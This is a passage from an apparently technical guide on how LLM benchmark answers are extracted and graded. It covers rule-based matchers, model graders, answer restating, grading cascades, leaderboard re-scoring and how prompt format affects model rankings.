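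Hugging Face estimated that a proper correction would require rerunning more than half of the examples. The leaderboard's full update had already taken eight years of GPU time, much of it for DROP. The harness had also followed the benchmark's official code very closely, so there was no correct version to switch to. Hugging Face removed DROP from the leaderboard until someone developed a new version.

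The same rules hurt some models' scores more than others, because the effect depended on how each model continued after its answer. The case also shows the value of comparing a new benchmark with established ones. The strange ranking revealed faults that nobody had noticed by reading the code.

### How often rule-based matchers are wrong

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured the error rates of three matchers on replies from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model. The questions came from four sets of mathematics problems and, in a further test, from WebInstruct-Verified, which covers subjects such as physics and finance. They counted a reply as correct if GPT-4o judged it so, and GPT-4o agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 1,000.

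All three matchers had a precision of about 99 percent or more on mathematics, so nearly every reply they accepted was correct. The table gives each matcher's recall, r, which is the share of correct replies it accepted.

| Matcher | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Mean of the four | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
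| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

VERL's matcher, which mainly compares text, produced both the often-quoted average recall of 86 percent and the low of 78 percent on Skywork-OR1. The other two matchers can parse LaTeX and missed about half as many correct answers. On WebInstruct-Verified, which covers a wider range of subjects, even the best of the three rejected 42 percent of correct replies, so an evaluator should retest a matcher used for mathematics before applying it to general science.

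High precision does not guarantee a low false acceptance rate, e. In the notation used earlier, precision is a·r / (a·r + (1 − a)·e). If precision is 0.99, r is 0.9 and half of a model's replies are correct, e is about 0.01. If 90 percent are correct, e is about 0.08, because there are so few wrong replies that accepting 8 percent of them hardly affects precision. Those false acceptances also add less than a point to the model's score, so false rejections remain the larger concern.

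Recall was lower for stronger models. Math-Verify's recall averaged 0.92 on replies from two reasoning models and was higher on replies from two weaker ones. Huang and colleagues explain that only the stronger models solve the hardest questions, whose answers are often complicated expressions that the rules misjudge. These errors can shrink or reverse the stronger model's lead, as in the earlier example of models X and Y.

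Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of scoring errors in reinforcement learning, where scoring programs decide which replies a model should learn from. They conclude that rule-based answer matchers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In one study, a matcher rejected 10.4 percent of the correct replies on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones. Another study found that 16.4 percent of a model's answers that had been marked wrong were right. They had been marked wrong because the reference answer was incomplete or the matcher failed to recognize an equivalent answer.

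### Seven kinds of false rejection

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 replies that a rule-based matcher had rejected. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had written the replies to problems from a large mathematics collection. Two language models reviewed each reply, and the researchers counted a rejection as false when both models judged the reply correct. They then checked 200 of these false rejections by hand and disagreed with the models on only one.

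By this count, 38.5 percent of the rejected replies were correct. The share of all correct replies that the matcher rejected is a different figure, because it also depends on how many the matcher accepted. If a matcher accepted 80 percent of a model's replies, all of them correct, and 38.5 percent of the other 20 percent were correct, true accuracy would be 87.7 percent and r would be 0.91. The sample included only replies with a boxed answer, so the 38.5 percent figure excludes failures to find an answer.

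Xu and colleagues sorted the errors into seven classes. The examples below are theirs, in ordinary notation.

| Class | Reference answer | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | `18.8°` | `18.8` |
| Mathematical notation | `(−∞, −5)` | `k < −5` |
| Equivalent expressions | `(1 − p²)/3` | `(−p² + 1)/3` |
| Form of a number | `600/7` | `85.71` |
| Language and context | `Any odd number of participants` | `odd` |
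| Sets and lists | `(6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5)` | `(9,3), (6,3), (54,5), (9,5)` |
| Choice of symbols | `… + πk` | `… + nπ` |

Language differences were the most common class, followed by formatting and notation. A benchmark author can prevent many of these before writing any matching code. Asking for a number without its unit prevents the mismatch in the first example, and asking for an interval prevents the one in the second. If the reference is a list, the author can state in the question whether the order matters. If it doesn't, the program can sort both lists before comparing them. Symbolic comparison handles the reordered terms in the third example.

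Whether some of these rejections are errors depends on the question. The reply 85.71 is a good answer if the question asks for two decimals, but only an approximation if it asks for an exact value. In another of the researchers' examples, 1.3 percent counts as a match for 1.27 percent, which is reasonable only if the question does not specify the precision. A matcher that compares two answers without using the question cannot settle such cases. It also could not settle an example from Huang and colleagues, in which π/4 and 45° are the same answer because the question asks for an angle.

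An evaluator can find many of these faults before running a model. The first test is to submit each reference answer as if it were a reply, because Xin cites earlier work in which a standard harness accepted only about 94 percent of its own reference answers. The second is to add a full stop, a unit or a line break to the answer, which should not change the verdict. The third is to change the number by one, which should lead to a rejection. After the run, reading a sample of each model's rejected replies shows whether some models are wrongly rejected more often than others.

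Rule-based matching rarely accepts a wrong answer, so the doubtful cases are mostly among the answers it rejects. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) therefore accepts every answer that passes a symbolic check and sends only the rest to a panel of language models. People review 30 percent of the answers sent to the panel.

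## Using a language model to extract or grade answers

Even carefully written rules will fail on some replies. A language model can process many of these replies correctly, but it also makes errors. Evaluators use models for three jobs, and in each one, including the question in the model's input can cause errors.

| Job | What the model receives | What it returns | How the question can mislead it |
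|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting | The reply, usually with the question and options | The answer given in the reply, or "no valid answer" | It may solve the question and return its own answer |
| Grading | The reference answer and the reply, usually with the question | Correct or incorrect, sometimes also invalid | It may trust its own knowledge over the reference |
| Restating | The original prompt and the tested model's whole reply | The answer in a short form | It may finish or redo the reasoning |

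Suppose a reply to the duck question stops after "Nine eggs are left, and each sells for two dollars." An extractor should return no answer, and a grader should mark the reply incorrect. A model asked to restate the answer would probably write 18, and the reply would then be marked correct.

### Extracting the answer

*xFinder* (2024) introduced small models trained to find the final answer in a reply. The smallest, with 500 million parameters, extracted 93.4 percent of answers correctly in the developers' tests, compared with 74.4 percent for the best evaluation framework based on regular expressions.

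Molfese and colleagues compared two xFinder models with the human readings described earlier. When the prompt set a format, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 98.4 for agreement with people, and regular expressions scored 97.9. On the longer chain-of-thought replies, the model had a larger lead over regular expressions but was less reliable, scoring 89.7 against their 84.3. Two people reading the same replies scored 97.0.

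Most of its disagreements with people were over replies that people had labelled as having no valid answer. In one such reply, the reasoning placed most Venus figurines in Europe, but the final line was "Answer: B. Africa". Others argued for several options in turn and called each one correct. The researchers built 1,000 test replies of each kind and checked them by hand. The 8-billion-parameter version flagged only 1.9 percent of the replies whose reasoning contradicted the answer and 10.9 percent of those that gave several answers. The 500-million-parameter version flagged 0.6 and 0.9 percent, respectively.

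The first figure depends on a debatable rule, since an evaluator could reasonably treat the last line of a reply as the model's answer and accept "B. Africa". Replies that endorse several options are a clearer failure, because any single letter the extractor returns is partly the extractor's choice.

A further test suggests that xFinder sometimes solved the question itself. The researchers gave it text that listed the options and said the right one was easy to identify, without naming it. On a corrected version of MMLU, the 8B model returned a letter for 58.9 percent of these texts, and 68.2 percent of those letters were right, compared with about 25 percent expected from guessing. About 40 percent of the texts would therefore have been scored as correct answers. With another wording, the smaller model returned a letter for 96.9 percent of texts, but only 23.1 percent of those letters were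 right, so it seems to have picked letters without solving the questions.

These texts are artificial, but replies without a valid answer do occur. People found 58 among 1,000 ordinary replies, and 29 of those came from the 250 written with chain of thought. An evaluator can test an extractor for this fault by deleting the final answer from some replies and counting how often the extractor still returns one. Withholding the question should also help, since the extractor needs only the options to match "$18" to B, and it never needs the reference answer.

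Extraction can be very accurate when the task is clearer. *LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark of formal logic, checked a model extractor on 100 replies. A first review flagged five cases, and a person then read those and ten of the others. In the only clear error, the extractor missed that the tested model had changed part of its answer midway. Because the sample is so small, the true error rate could still be around 5 percent.

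### Grading against the reference

Answer matching, described earlier as a replacement for listed options, is one form of model-based grading, which can recognise equivalent answers that rules miss. Huang and colleagues report that model-based grading raised recall from 84 to 92 percent on the difficult Skywork-OR1 mathematics problems. The 84 percent figure matches the average of the three rule-based matchers they tested. They also found that meaningless text could cause many graders, including some trained for the task, to accept wrong answers.

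Unlike rules, models err more often by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting correct ones. One grader in the review by Gupta and Joshi accepted 33.6 percent of wrong replies on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones. AceMath-7B-RM was an exception: in a test with deliberately corrupted answers, it accepted only 2.0 percent of the wrong replies but rejected 39.2 percent of the correct ones. By the earlier formula, a model with a true accuracy of 50 percent would score 59 percent with the first grader's error rates and 31 percent with the second's.

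*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a strict symbolic matcher with an 8B model grader on 400 replies. The matcher made no false acceptances, so its true rate is probably below 0.75 percent. In every disagreement, the model accepted a reply that the matcher had rejected, sometimes correctly. With GPT-5.5 as the grader, about 68 percent of the replies that only the grader accepted either were correct answers that the matcher couldn't handle or had a faulty reference answer. The researchers kept the strict matcher and reported its strictness, which is sensible when false acceptances would do more harm than false rejections.

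#### Trained graders and general models

*CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained graders of three sizes and tested them on replies that are hard to grade. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Grader | Mathematics | General reasoning | Knowledge | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0 | 58.9 | 55.8 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o | 63.9 | 78.7 | 79.8 | 83.2 | 76.4 |
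| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.4 | 81.5 | 80.6 | 84.7 | 79.1 |
| xVerify-8B | 64.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 | 88.7 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.6 | 85.4 | 84.0 | 88.4 | 81.1 |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 76.3 | 88.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 | 85.0 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 84.1 | 92.1 | 95.1 | 91.8 | 90.8 |

These error rates are for a filtered set of replies, not ordinary ones. The researchers started with more than 1.3 million replies and discarded those on which three Qwen2.5 models gave the same verdict. This filtering also makes the test unusually hard for Qwen2.5. About six in ten of the remaining replies were wrong or invalid, so a grader that rejected everything would score about 60 percent.

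The trained graders had an advantage because their training data came from the same collection as the test data, although it included no test replies. On a hard test by other researchers, CompassVerifier-7B led DeepSeek-V3 by 6.3 points, down from 8.4. The wording of the grading prompt affected scores there too. Qwen2.5-72B scored 78.5 percent with the prompt written by Liu and colleagues and about 63 percent with the prompt supplied with the test. The xVerify models did not follow the second prompt at all.

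Some errors came from misunderstanding what the question required. If a question asks for a simplified expression, an equivalent but unsimplified one is wrong. If the reference lists several acceptable answers, a reply needs only one of them. The other graders had the most difficulty with answers that were sequences of items. General models were also poor at recognising truncated or repetitive replies as invalid, so a program should check for those before calling a grader.

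The best grader also depends on the subject. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 3,989 advanced science and mathematics questions for *VerifyBench*. People labelled one reply to each question, written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts when graders received the whole reply and could write up to 4,000 tokens.

| Grader | Mathematics | Chemistry | Biology | Physics | Overall |
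|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-9B, trained for grading | 82.8 | 96.2 | 90.0 | 94.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, general | 85.4 | 92.6 | 84.3 | 97.0 | 91.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general | 77.9 | 89.5 | 54.6 | 86.7 | 82.4 |

Training helped the grader in chemistry and biology, where one substance or organism can have several names. But Qwen3-14B did better in mathematics and physics, and the trained grader and Qwen3-14B performed equally well overall. With a limit of eight tokens, Qwen3-14B gave no valid verdicts because it reasons before giving one. A token limit can therefore prevent a grader from reaching a verdict, just as it can cut off the model being tested.

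Graders with similar accuracy can shift scores in opposite directions. In mathematics, with the eight-token limit, 82 percent of xVerify-8B's verdicts were correct, compared with 78 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's. But xVerify accepted only 56 percent of the correct replies, while Qwen2.5 accepted 92 percent, so most of Qwen2.5's errors must have been wrong replies that it accepted. These acceptance rates are only a rough guide, because those of two other xVerify models appear to have changed places between the results for short and long outputs.

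#### When the grader disagrees with the reference

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether graders use the reference answer they are given. They replaced reference answers, such as the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, with other names that were either plausible or drawn at random from answers of the same type. A grader should then accept replies that match the new reference and reject those that match the old one.

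On SciQ, a set of science questions, replacing the reference answers with random ones lowered GPT-4o's share of correct verdicts from 98.5 to 49.8 percent. Plausible replacements lowered it from 99.1 to 77.1 percent. The largest losses came from graders rejecting replies that matched the new reference. The loss almost vanished when the replacement was the answer the grader would have given, so the graders could follow the procedure but relied on their own knowledge when it conflicted with the reference.

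A more direct instruction reduced GPT-4o's loss with random replacements on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason first increased the loss to 66.2. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. Sun and colleagues suggest that stronger models may make this bias worse, but they infer this from how GPT-5.2 answered questions, not from how it graded replies. The GPT-5 result is more direct evidence, and it suggests the opposite.

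Random replacements are often absurd, so these losses overstate the problem for an ordinary benchmark. They matter more when a grounding instruction makes a false statement the correct answer, as in the earlier toothache passage. An exact-match rule would avoid this bias, and withholding the question from the grader might reduce it. But the grader sometimes needs the question to decide whether two answers match, as with π/4 and 45°.

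#### Reading the verdict

The scoring program also has to extract the verdict from the grader's output. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a program that searched for "CORRECT" before "INCORRECT". Because "INCORRECT" contains "CORRECT", the program read every "INCORRECT" verdict as "CORRECT". The researchers noticed because the results were impossible given the transcripts they had read. They fixed this by matching whole words and testing for "INCORRECT" first.

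Checking for implausible totals can expose other broken graders. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* reports how different graders scored Qwen3-32B's replies on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Three graders gave accuracies between 47.6 and 49.5 percent, but Qwen3-32B gave its own replies 3.1 percent, R1-Llama-8B gave them 93.9 percent and xVerify-8B gave them zero. A human check of 100 replies confirmed that these last three graders were biased towards one verdict. An evaluator who used only one of them could have mistaken its bias for the tested model's actual accuracy.

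### Asking the tested model to restate its answer

The same study proposes Answer Regeneration, which needs neither a complex extraction rule nor a grader:

1. The tested model answers the question with its usual reasoning.
2. The program sends back the original prompt and the full reply, followed by "Answer:".
3. The model replies again with its reasoning mode off.
4. The program takes the most probable option letter or, if there are no options, extracts the answer from the short new reply.

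For each model and benchmark, the table compares this method with the best of several hand-written rules. The researchers chose each rule after seeing the scores, so the comparison favours the rules.

| Model | MMLU, best rule | MMLU, restated | GSM8K, best rule | GSM8K, restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1 | 87.1 | 93.5 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.8 | 85.0 | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.1 | 83.3 | 91.9 | 91.1 |
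| R1-Llama-8B | 64.8 | 68.8 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 77.6 | 80.7 | 85.8 | 91.1 |

Restating raised nine of the ten scores. On MMLU, it also put the three Qwen3 models in order of size, which the researchers take as a sign of accuracy. This is weak evidence, because a larger model is not necessarily better on every benchmark.

Comparing both methods with human labels is a stronger test. The researchers labelled the answer given in each of 300 MMLU replies where the rule and the restated answer differed. The restated answers matched these labels far more often than the rule's answers did. On GSM8K, the restated answer was right in 16.3 percent of the disagreements, the rule's answer was right in 6.1 percent, and neither was right in the remaining 77.6 percent.

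The researchers acknowledge that the second pass can change the answer. R1-Llama-8B's MMLU replies scored 68.8 percent when it restated them itself, 67.5 percent when the much smaller Gemma 3 1B did so and 72.5 percent when Qwen3-8B did. Qwen3-8B is better at MMLU than R1-Llama-8B, so it probably corrected some answers instead of just restating them.

However, most of the gain over the rules seems to come from reading the responses. When Llama 3.2 1B extracted the answers, Qwen3-32B's score rose from 82.1 percent under the best rule to 86.5 percent. Llama 3.2 1B itself scores only about 45 percent on the corrected version of MMLU, according to Molfese and colleagues, so it could hardly have improved a much stronger model's answers by solving the questions again.

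Restating can also supply an answer that the model never gave. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, between 2.8 and 6.8 percent of the MMLU replies had unfinished reasoning, and the second pass still chose an option for them. That option may be a fair estimate of what the model had worked out, but a user would have received no answer. An evaluator can separate these cases by recording whether the first reply contained a final answer. If it did, the restated answer should match it, and a person should check any that differ.

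The researchers recommend that the tested model restate its own answers, because giving the final answer is part of what the benchmark measures. This also avoids crediting the tested model with another model's ability. If the evaluator only wants to extract the answer from the original reply, a small, fixed model is a reasonable alternative, provided that it is too weak to solve the questions.

### A rule first, then a model, then human readers

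An evaluator can combine the methods in a cascade. A precise rule accepts the replies it recognises, a model grades only those the rule rejects, and people read a sample. Huang and colleagues tested the first two stages on Skywork-OR1, with Math-Verify as the rule. On its own, Math-Verify had 98.8 percent precision and 87.7 percent recall.

| Model grader | Precision, model alone | Recall, model alone | Precision, rule first | Recall, rule first |
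|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 94.8 | 72.1 | 95.4 | 90.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 96.7 | 88.2 | 97.6 | 91.9 |
| xVerify-3B | 98.9 | 92.5 | 98.9 | 95.8 |
| General-Verifier, trained for grading | 98.0 | 95.8 | 98.0 | 97.6 |

The rule helped the smallest model most, because that model sometimes reasoned at length about an easy match and then rejected it. Any errors in GPT-4o's labels also affect the figures.

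Let r₁ and e₁ be the chances that the rule accepts a correct reply and a wrong one. Let r₂ and e₂ be the same chances for the model among replies that the rule has rejected. The cascade then has

**r = r₁ + (1 − r₁)·r₂**

**e = e₁ + (1 − e₁)·e₂**

General-Verifier accepted 84 percent of the correct replies that Math-Verify had rejected. The formula gives 0.877 + 0.123 × 0.84 = 0.980, close to the measured 0.976. The second stage can raise r and e but never lower them, so it cannot remove the rule's false acceptances.

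Li and colleagues recommend a different order but did not test it. A lenient general model grades first, and a stricter trained grader second. A reply has to pass both, which reduces false acceptances but loses every correct reply that either model rejects.

A hypothetical run of 1,000 replies, 700 of them correct, shows how errors pass through the rule-first cascade. The example uses error rates close to those of Math-Verify and General-Verifier on Skywork-OR1.

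| Stage completed | False rejections | False acceptances | Measured accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 84 | 7 | 62.3 |
| Model grades the 377 rejected replies and accepts 83 | 13 | 19 | 70.6 |
| People read those 83 and reject 12 | 13 | 7 | 69.4 |

The score after the second stage is close to the true 70 percent partly because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. They might not for another model, so the evaluator needs to know the size of each. Reading a third of the 294 replies that both stages rejected would turn up about four correct ones, which suggests 13 in total. The rule's seven false acceptances are harder to find because only about one in 89 of the replies it accepted is wrong.

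Each stage changes the kinds of error that remain:

| Stage | Errors it removes | Errors it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Model errors on answers in a familiar form | Rejects unfamiliar wording or notation; occasionally accepts a number from the working |
| Model | Many rejections due to wording, notation or units | Accepts some wrong answers; may override the reference |
| Human reading | Errors in the replies read; repeated faults in the program or references | Human mistakes; sampling error when scaled up to all replies |

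Human review should cover accepted replies as well as rejected ones. *GEMS* (2026) used rules to grade replies to 50 GSM8K problems, and people then read every reply the rules rejected. They marked a reply correct if the rules had missed a clearly stated correct answer, but not if the reply was cut off or its final answer was wrong. This review can only raise a score, since nobody rereads the accepted replies.

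*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to review 10 to 20 near misses in each of nine groups, and the researchers checked every discrepancy Claude reported. This small sample exposed a fault in the extractor, which took the first answer tag in a reply even when the model was only quoting the instructions and gave its real answer later. The fault affected more than 7,500 scored rows.

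Reference answers also need checking, because neither a rule nor a grader that treats the reference as correct can detect errors in them. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* flagged 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the reference. An automated check with web search covered 998 of them, confirming 238 reference errors and classifying 653 flags as false alarms. Agreement among models is therefore useful for choosing questions to review, but it doesn't justify changing a reference answer without checking it.

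An evaluator who has saved the original replies can fix a fault in the extractor, grader or reference answer and then rescore the replies without generating them again. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, generating the replies took hours, while regrading them took minutes and about 1,000 grader calls per model.

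## Checking whether format distorts a comparison between models

A scoring rule that suits some models better than others can reorder a leaderboard. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes the largest such case. In February 2025, the company replaced the scorer for MATH-Hard, one of the Open LLM Leaderboard's benchmarks, and re-scored all 3,751 submitted models. This version has 1,324 problems, all from the highest difficulty level of MATH.

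The old scorer required each reply to end with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Five solved examples in the prompt showed this form. The scorer extracted the answer from that ending, parsed it with SymPy and compared it with the reference. A reply that ended "So it's 1/9" scored zero, as did one that put the answer in `\boxed{}`. Some replies in the required form also failed, either because the parser couldn't read `100%` or an interval, or because the matcher didn't accept 0.333333 for 1/3.

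Switching to the new scorer, Math-Verify, raised the average model's score by 61 problems, or 4.66 points, but the gains varied widely between families. Qwen models' scores more than doubled, and DeepSeek models' almost tripled. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the MATH-Hard ranking, with models derived from Qwen just below them. In the overall ranking, which combines several benchmarks, the top four stayed the same, but many other models rose by 200 places or more.

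DeepSeek's models lost so much under the old rule because they usually boxed their answers, even after the five examples. The old scorer rejected every boxed answer that lacked the closing sentence, even if the mathematics was correct. If false acceptances were rare and Math-Verify missed few correct answers, the accuracy formula implies that the old scorer accepted less than half of the Qwen models' correct replies and little more than a third of DeepSeek's. A weaker model that copied the closing sentence faithfully lost only the answers that the parser or matcher mishandled.

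Hugging Face changed the extraction, parsing and comparison rules together, so the totals do not show how much each change contributed. The article's claim that the old problems are completely fixed is too strong, because Math-Verify still rejected a fifth of equivalent rewrites in Xin's later test, even in its better setting. The new ranking is more believable than the old one, but it still has scoring errors.

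### The same replies under strict and lenient rules

An evaluator can measure this distortion by publishing two scores for the same replies. MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* describes how this is done for a benchmark that asks vision-language models to measure and locate things in medical images. The benchmark's published scores count an answer only if it appears between answer tags. For a second set of reports, a language model rereads every reply and looks for the answer anywhere in it.

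| Task | Replies from 18 models | Readable, strict rule (%) | Readable, after rereading (%) | Model with most strict rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour or lesion size | 43,938 | 77.0 | 89.7 | Llama-3.2-11B, 85% |
| Angle or distance | 37,080 | 73.8 | 90.1 | Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 90.8% |
| Detection | 415,278 | 93.4 | 98.4 | GLM-4.6V, 40.0% |

The percentages that the documentation calls success rates must count readable answers, not accurate ones, because the strict figures are exactly 100 minus the share of rejected replies. Llama-3.2-11B's rate on tumours rose from 14.5 to 97.9 percent, so nearly all its replies contained a measurement, but the rate doesn't show whether those measurements were accurate.

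The rules for the rereading model are meant to stop it from solving the question itself, as xFinder sometimes did. The model never receives the image or the reference answer. It has to quote the sentence that contains the answer, and a program then finds that sentence in the original reply and copies the digits from there. The rereading model's answer never replaces one that the strict rule has already found. This protects the published scores from the rereading model's errors, but it also keeps any wrong number that the strict rule picked up.

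A part of the reply that both a strict parser and a looser one can read is a useful control. *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026) reports that a small model labelling security logs had an accuracy on threat type of 0 percent with a strict parser and 76 percent with a looser one, while its accuracy on severity was 58 percent with both. The test had only 50 examples, but the unchanged severity score makes a general fault in the looser parser less likely.

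Lenient scoring can lower a model's score as well as raise it. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), a strict parser rejected 3,599 of 6,175 replies, mostly because the model had added a paragraph after the required JSON label. Accepting the first label anywhere in the reply cut the rejection rate from 58.3 to 1.9 percent and raised overall accuracy from 85.7 to 90.2 percent. (These accuracies must leave out the rejected replies, since otherwise the first could not exceed 42 percent.) But on true claims that stayed true after rewording, average accuracy fell from 79.1 to 71.5 percent, because the strict parser had been discarding wrong answers.

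A small lead can disappear when the scoring rule changes. In *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models*, one compression method led its rival under a strict rule, but under the last-number rule it had 816 correct answers to the rival's 818. On a second set of questions, each had 883.

### Base and tuned models under two graders

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. They scored the models' MATH-500 answers with both a standard rule-based grader and Math-Verify. Each model had 20 attempts per problem and received credit if any was correct. The table gives the tuned model's score minus the base model's.

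| Model | Standard grader | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +3.0 | +5.2 |
| SmolLM-3B | +14.2 | +11.6 |
| Llama-3B | +38.2 | +30.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | −12.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | −10.8 | −0.8 |
| Llama3-70B | +7.2 | +3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +5.4 | +3.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

After tuning, the two middle-sized Qwen models look much worse at mathematics with the standard grader but almost unchanged with Math-Verify. Kimi-K2's change of sign means little, since 0.4 points is two problems out of 500. There was a larger reversal between tuned models on a harder set of 279 problems. The standard grader put Kimi-K2 far ahead of Qwen3-14B, at 76.3 to 39.8 percent, while Math-Verify put Qwen3-14B ahead, at 68.1 to 64.9.

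Neither grader's verdicts can be treated as ground truth. When the researchers read some of the replies, they found that Math-Verify had rejected a correct answer of 1/4 because it used a different LaTeX command for fractions. Both graders rejected "C" where the reference was "(C)". Allowing 20 attempts also increases the chance of a false acceptance. If a grader has an independent 1 percent chance of accepting each wrong reply, a model that never solves a problem still has an 18 percent chance of getting credit for it.

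Tuned and base models also had different format instructions. Tuned models had to return JSON with their reasoning and answer in separate fields, while a small extractor model picked the answers out of the base models' free text. This difference may explain why, on GSM8K without solved examples in the prompt, tuned models from 8 billion to about a trillion parameters all scored between 67 and 70 percent, apart from Llama3-70B at 58. Qwen3-8B scored 68 percent here with 20 attempts, whereas Verma measured 93 percent with one. Munjal and colleagues conclude that tuned models depend on examples, but the JSON format or the extraction of answers from it seems at least as likely to have lowered the scores as faulty arithmetic.

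### Rankings under different prompt formats

Re-scoring changes only how the program treats fixed replies, whereas a different prompt can also change what the model answers. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, introduced FormatSpread, which searches equivalent prompt formats for a model's highest and lowest scores. The formats differed in details such as capitals, spaces and the punctuation after "Answer". Across 53 tasks, the median difference between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points, and on one task the difference for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points.

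Sclar and colleagues found that changing the format could change which model scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one format, there was a 14 percent chance that the other model would lead by at least 2 points with a different format. In 76 percent of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. The researchers therefore recommend reporting a range of scores over plausible formats.

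*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. It altered the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The table shows the average loss, in points, from the worst alteration of each kind.

| Model | Typos and other word changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Paraphrase |
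|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Word changes lowered these models' scores by similar amounts, so they should affect the ranking less than extra characters, which lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 22 points and GPT-5's by less than one. The rank correlations mostly fit this. Without solved examples, the ranking of six open models had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.67 with the original ranking after the researchers added quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, but 0.87 to 0.91 after they split words or put spaces around punctuation.

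A single alteration to the prompt changed the order of the six models in 63 percent of cases. That figure overstates the effect because it counts swaps between nearly equal models. Romanou and colleagues also ran each condition only once, so they could not separate the effect of the prompt from ordinary variation between runs.

Option labels alone can change how vision-language models rank. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, combined four kinds of label, four kinds of punctuation and three separators into 48 formats. In the worst case, changing the format moved LLaVA-OV from second-lowest of seven models to first, with a difference of nearly 50 points. Part of the cause is that some tokenisers join the bracket and letter in "(A" into one token, so the letter that the model has to produce never appears as a separate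 token in the prompt. Gemma-3's scores varied least, and its tokeniser always kept the bracket and letter separate.

Whether a change of format reverses a ranking also depends on the size of the original gap. On V*Bench, a test of fine detail in images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B beat the 32B version in seven of the 48 formats. GPT-5.2-mini scored about 10 points higher than GPT-5.2-nano on average and beat it in all 48.

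Better prompts can also change how models rank. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) reports that the best of several prompting methods raised average accuracy by 6 percent and changed the ranking on five of seven benchmarks. Models that didn't already reason at length gained the most.

Much of this instability may come from the scoring rather than the models. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 12 prompt wordings and scored the replies both with the usual rules and with a language model as grader. For multiple choice, the usual rule was option-probability scoring. The table shows the average correlation between the models' rankings under different wordings.

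| Benchmark | Usual rules | Language model as grader |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, four open models | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA, four open models | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond, four open models | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH, seven models | 0.96 | 0.96 |

MATH was stable under both methods because its rules already compared answers symbolically. The result for ARC-Challenge is strong evidence that scoring by option probabilities had exaggerated the effect of wording. But the correlation of 0.50 on GPQA-Diamond is still low. When people checked one model's replies to 50 GPQA-Diamond questions, only 52 percent of the questions received the same verdict under all 12 wordings. Better scoring removes much of the sensitivity to wording on some benchmarks, but the choice of prompt still matters.

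When a model grades the answers, the wording of its prompt can also affect the comparison. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewording the grader's instructions changed models' positions in 43 percent of comparisons on questions from SQuAD 2.0. GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third. Each ranking used only 100 replies, so some of the movement could be chance, but the evaluator should still use the same grader prompt for all models.

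### Should following the format count?

Programs that extract information or call tools have to parse a model's reply, so a correct answer in the wrong format can stop them. *FireBench* (2026) tests models with 21 output formats for this reason, including JSON, XML and boxes. On this view, ignoring a clear format instruction is a real error, and a score that doesn't penalize it overstates the model's usefulness.

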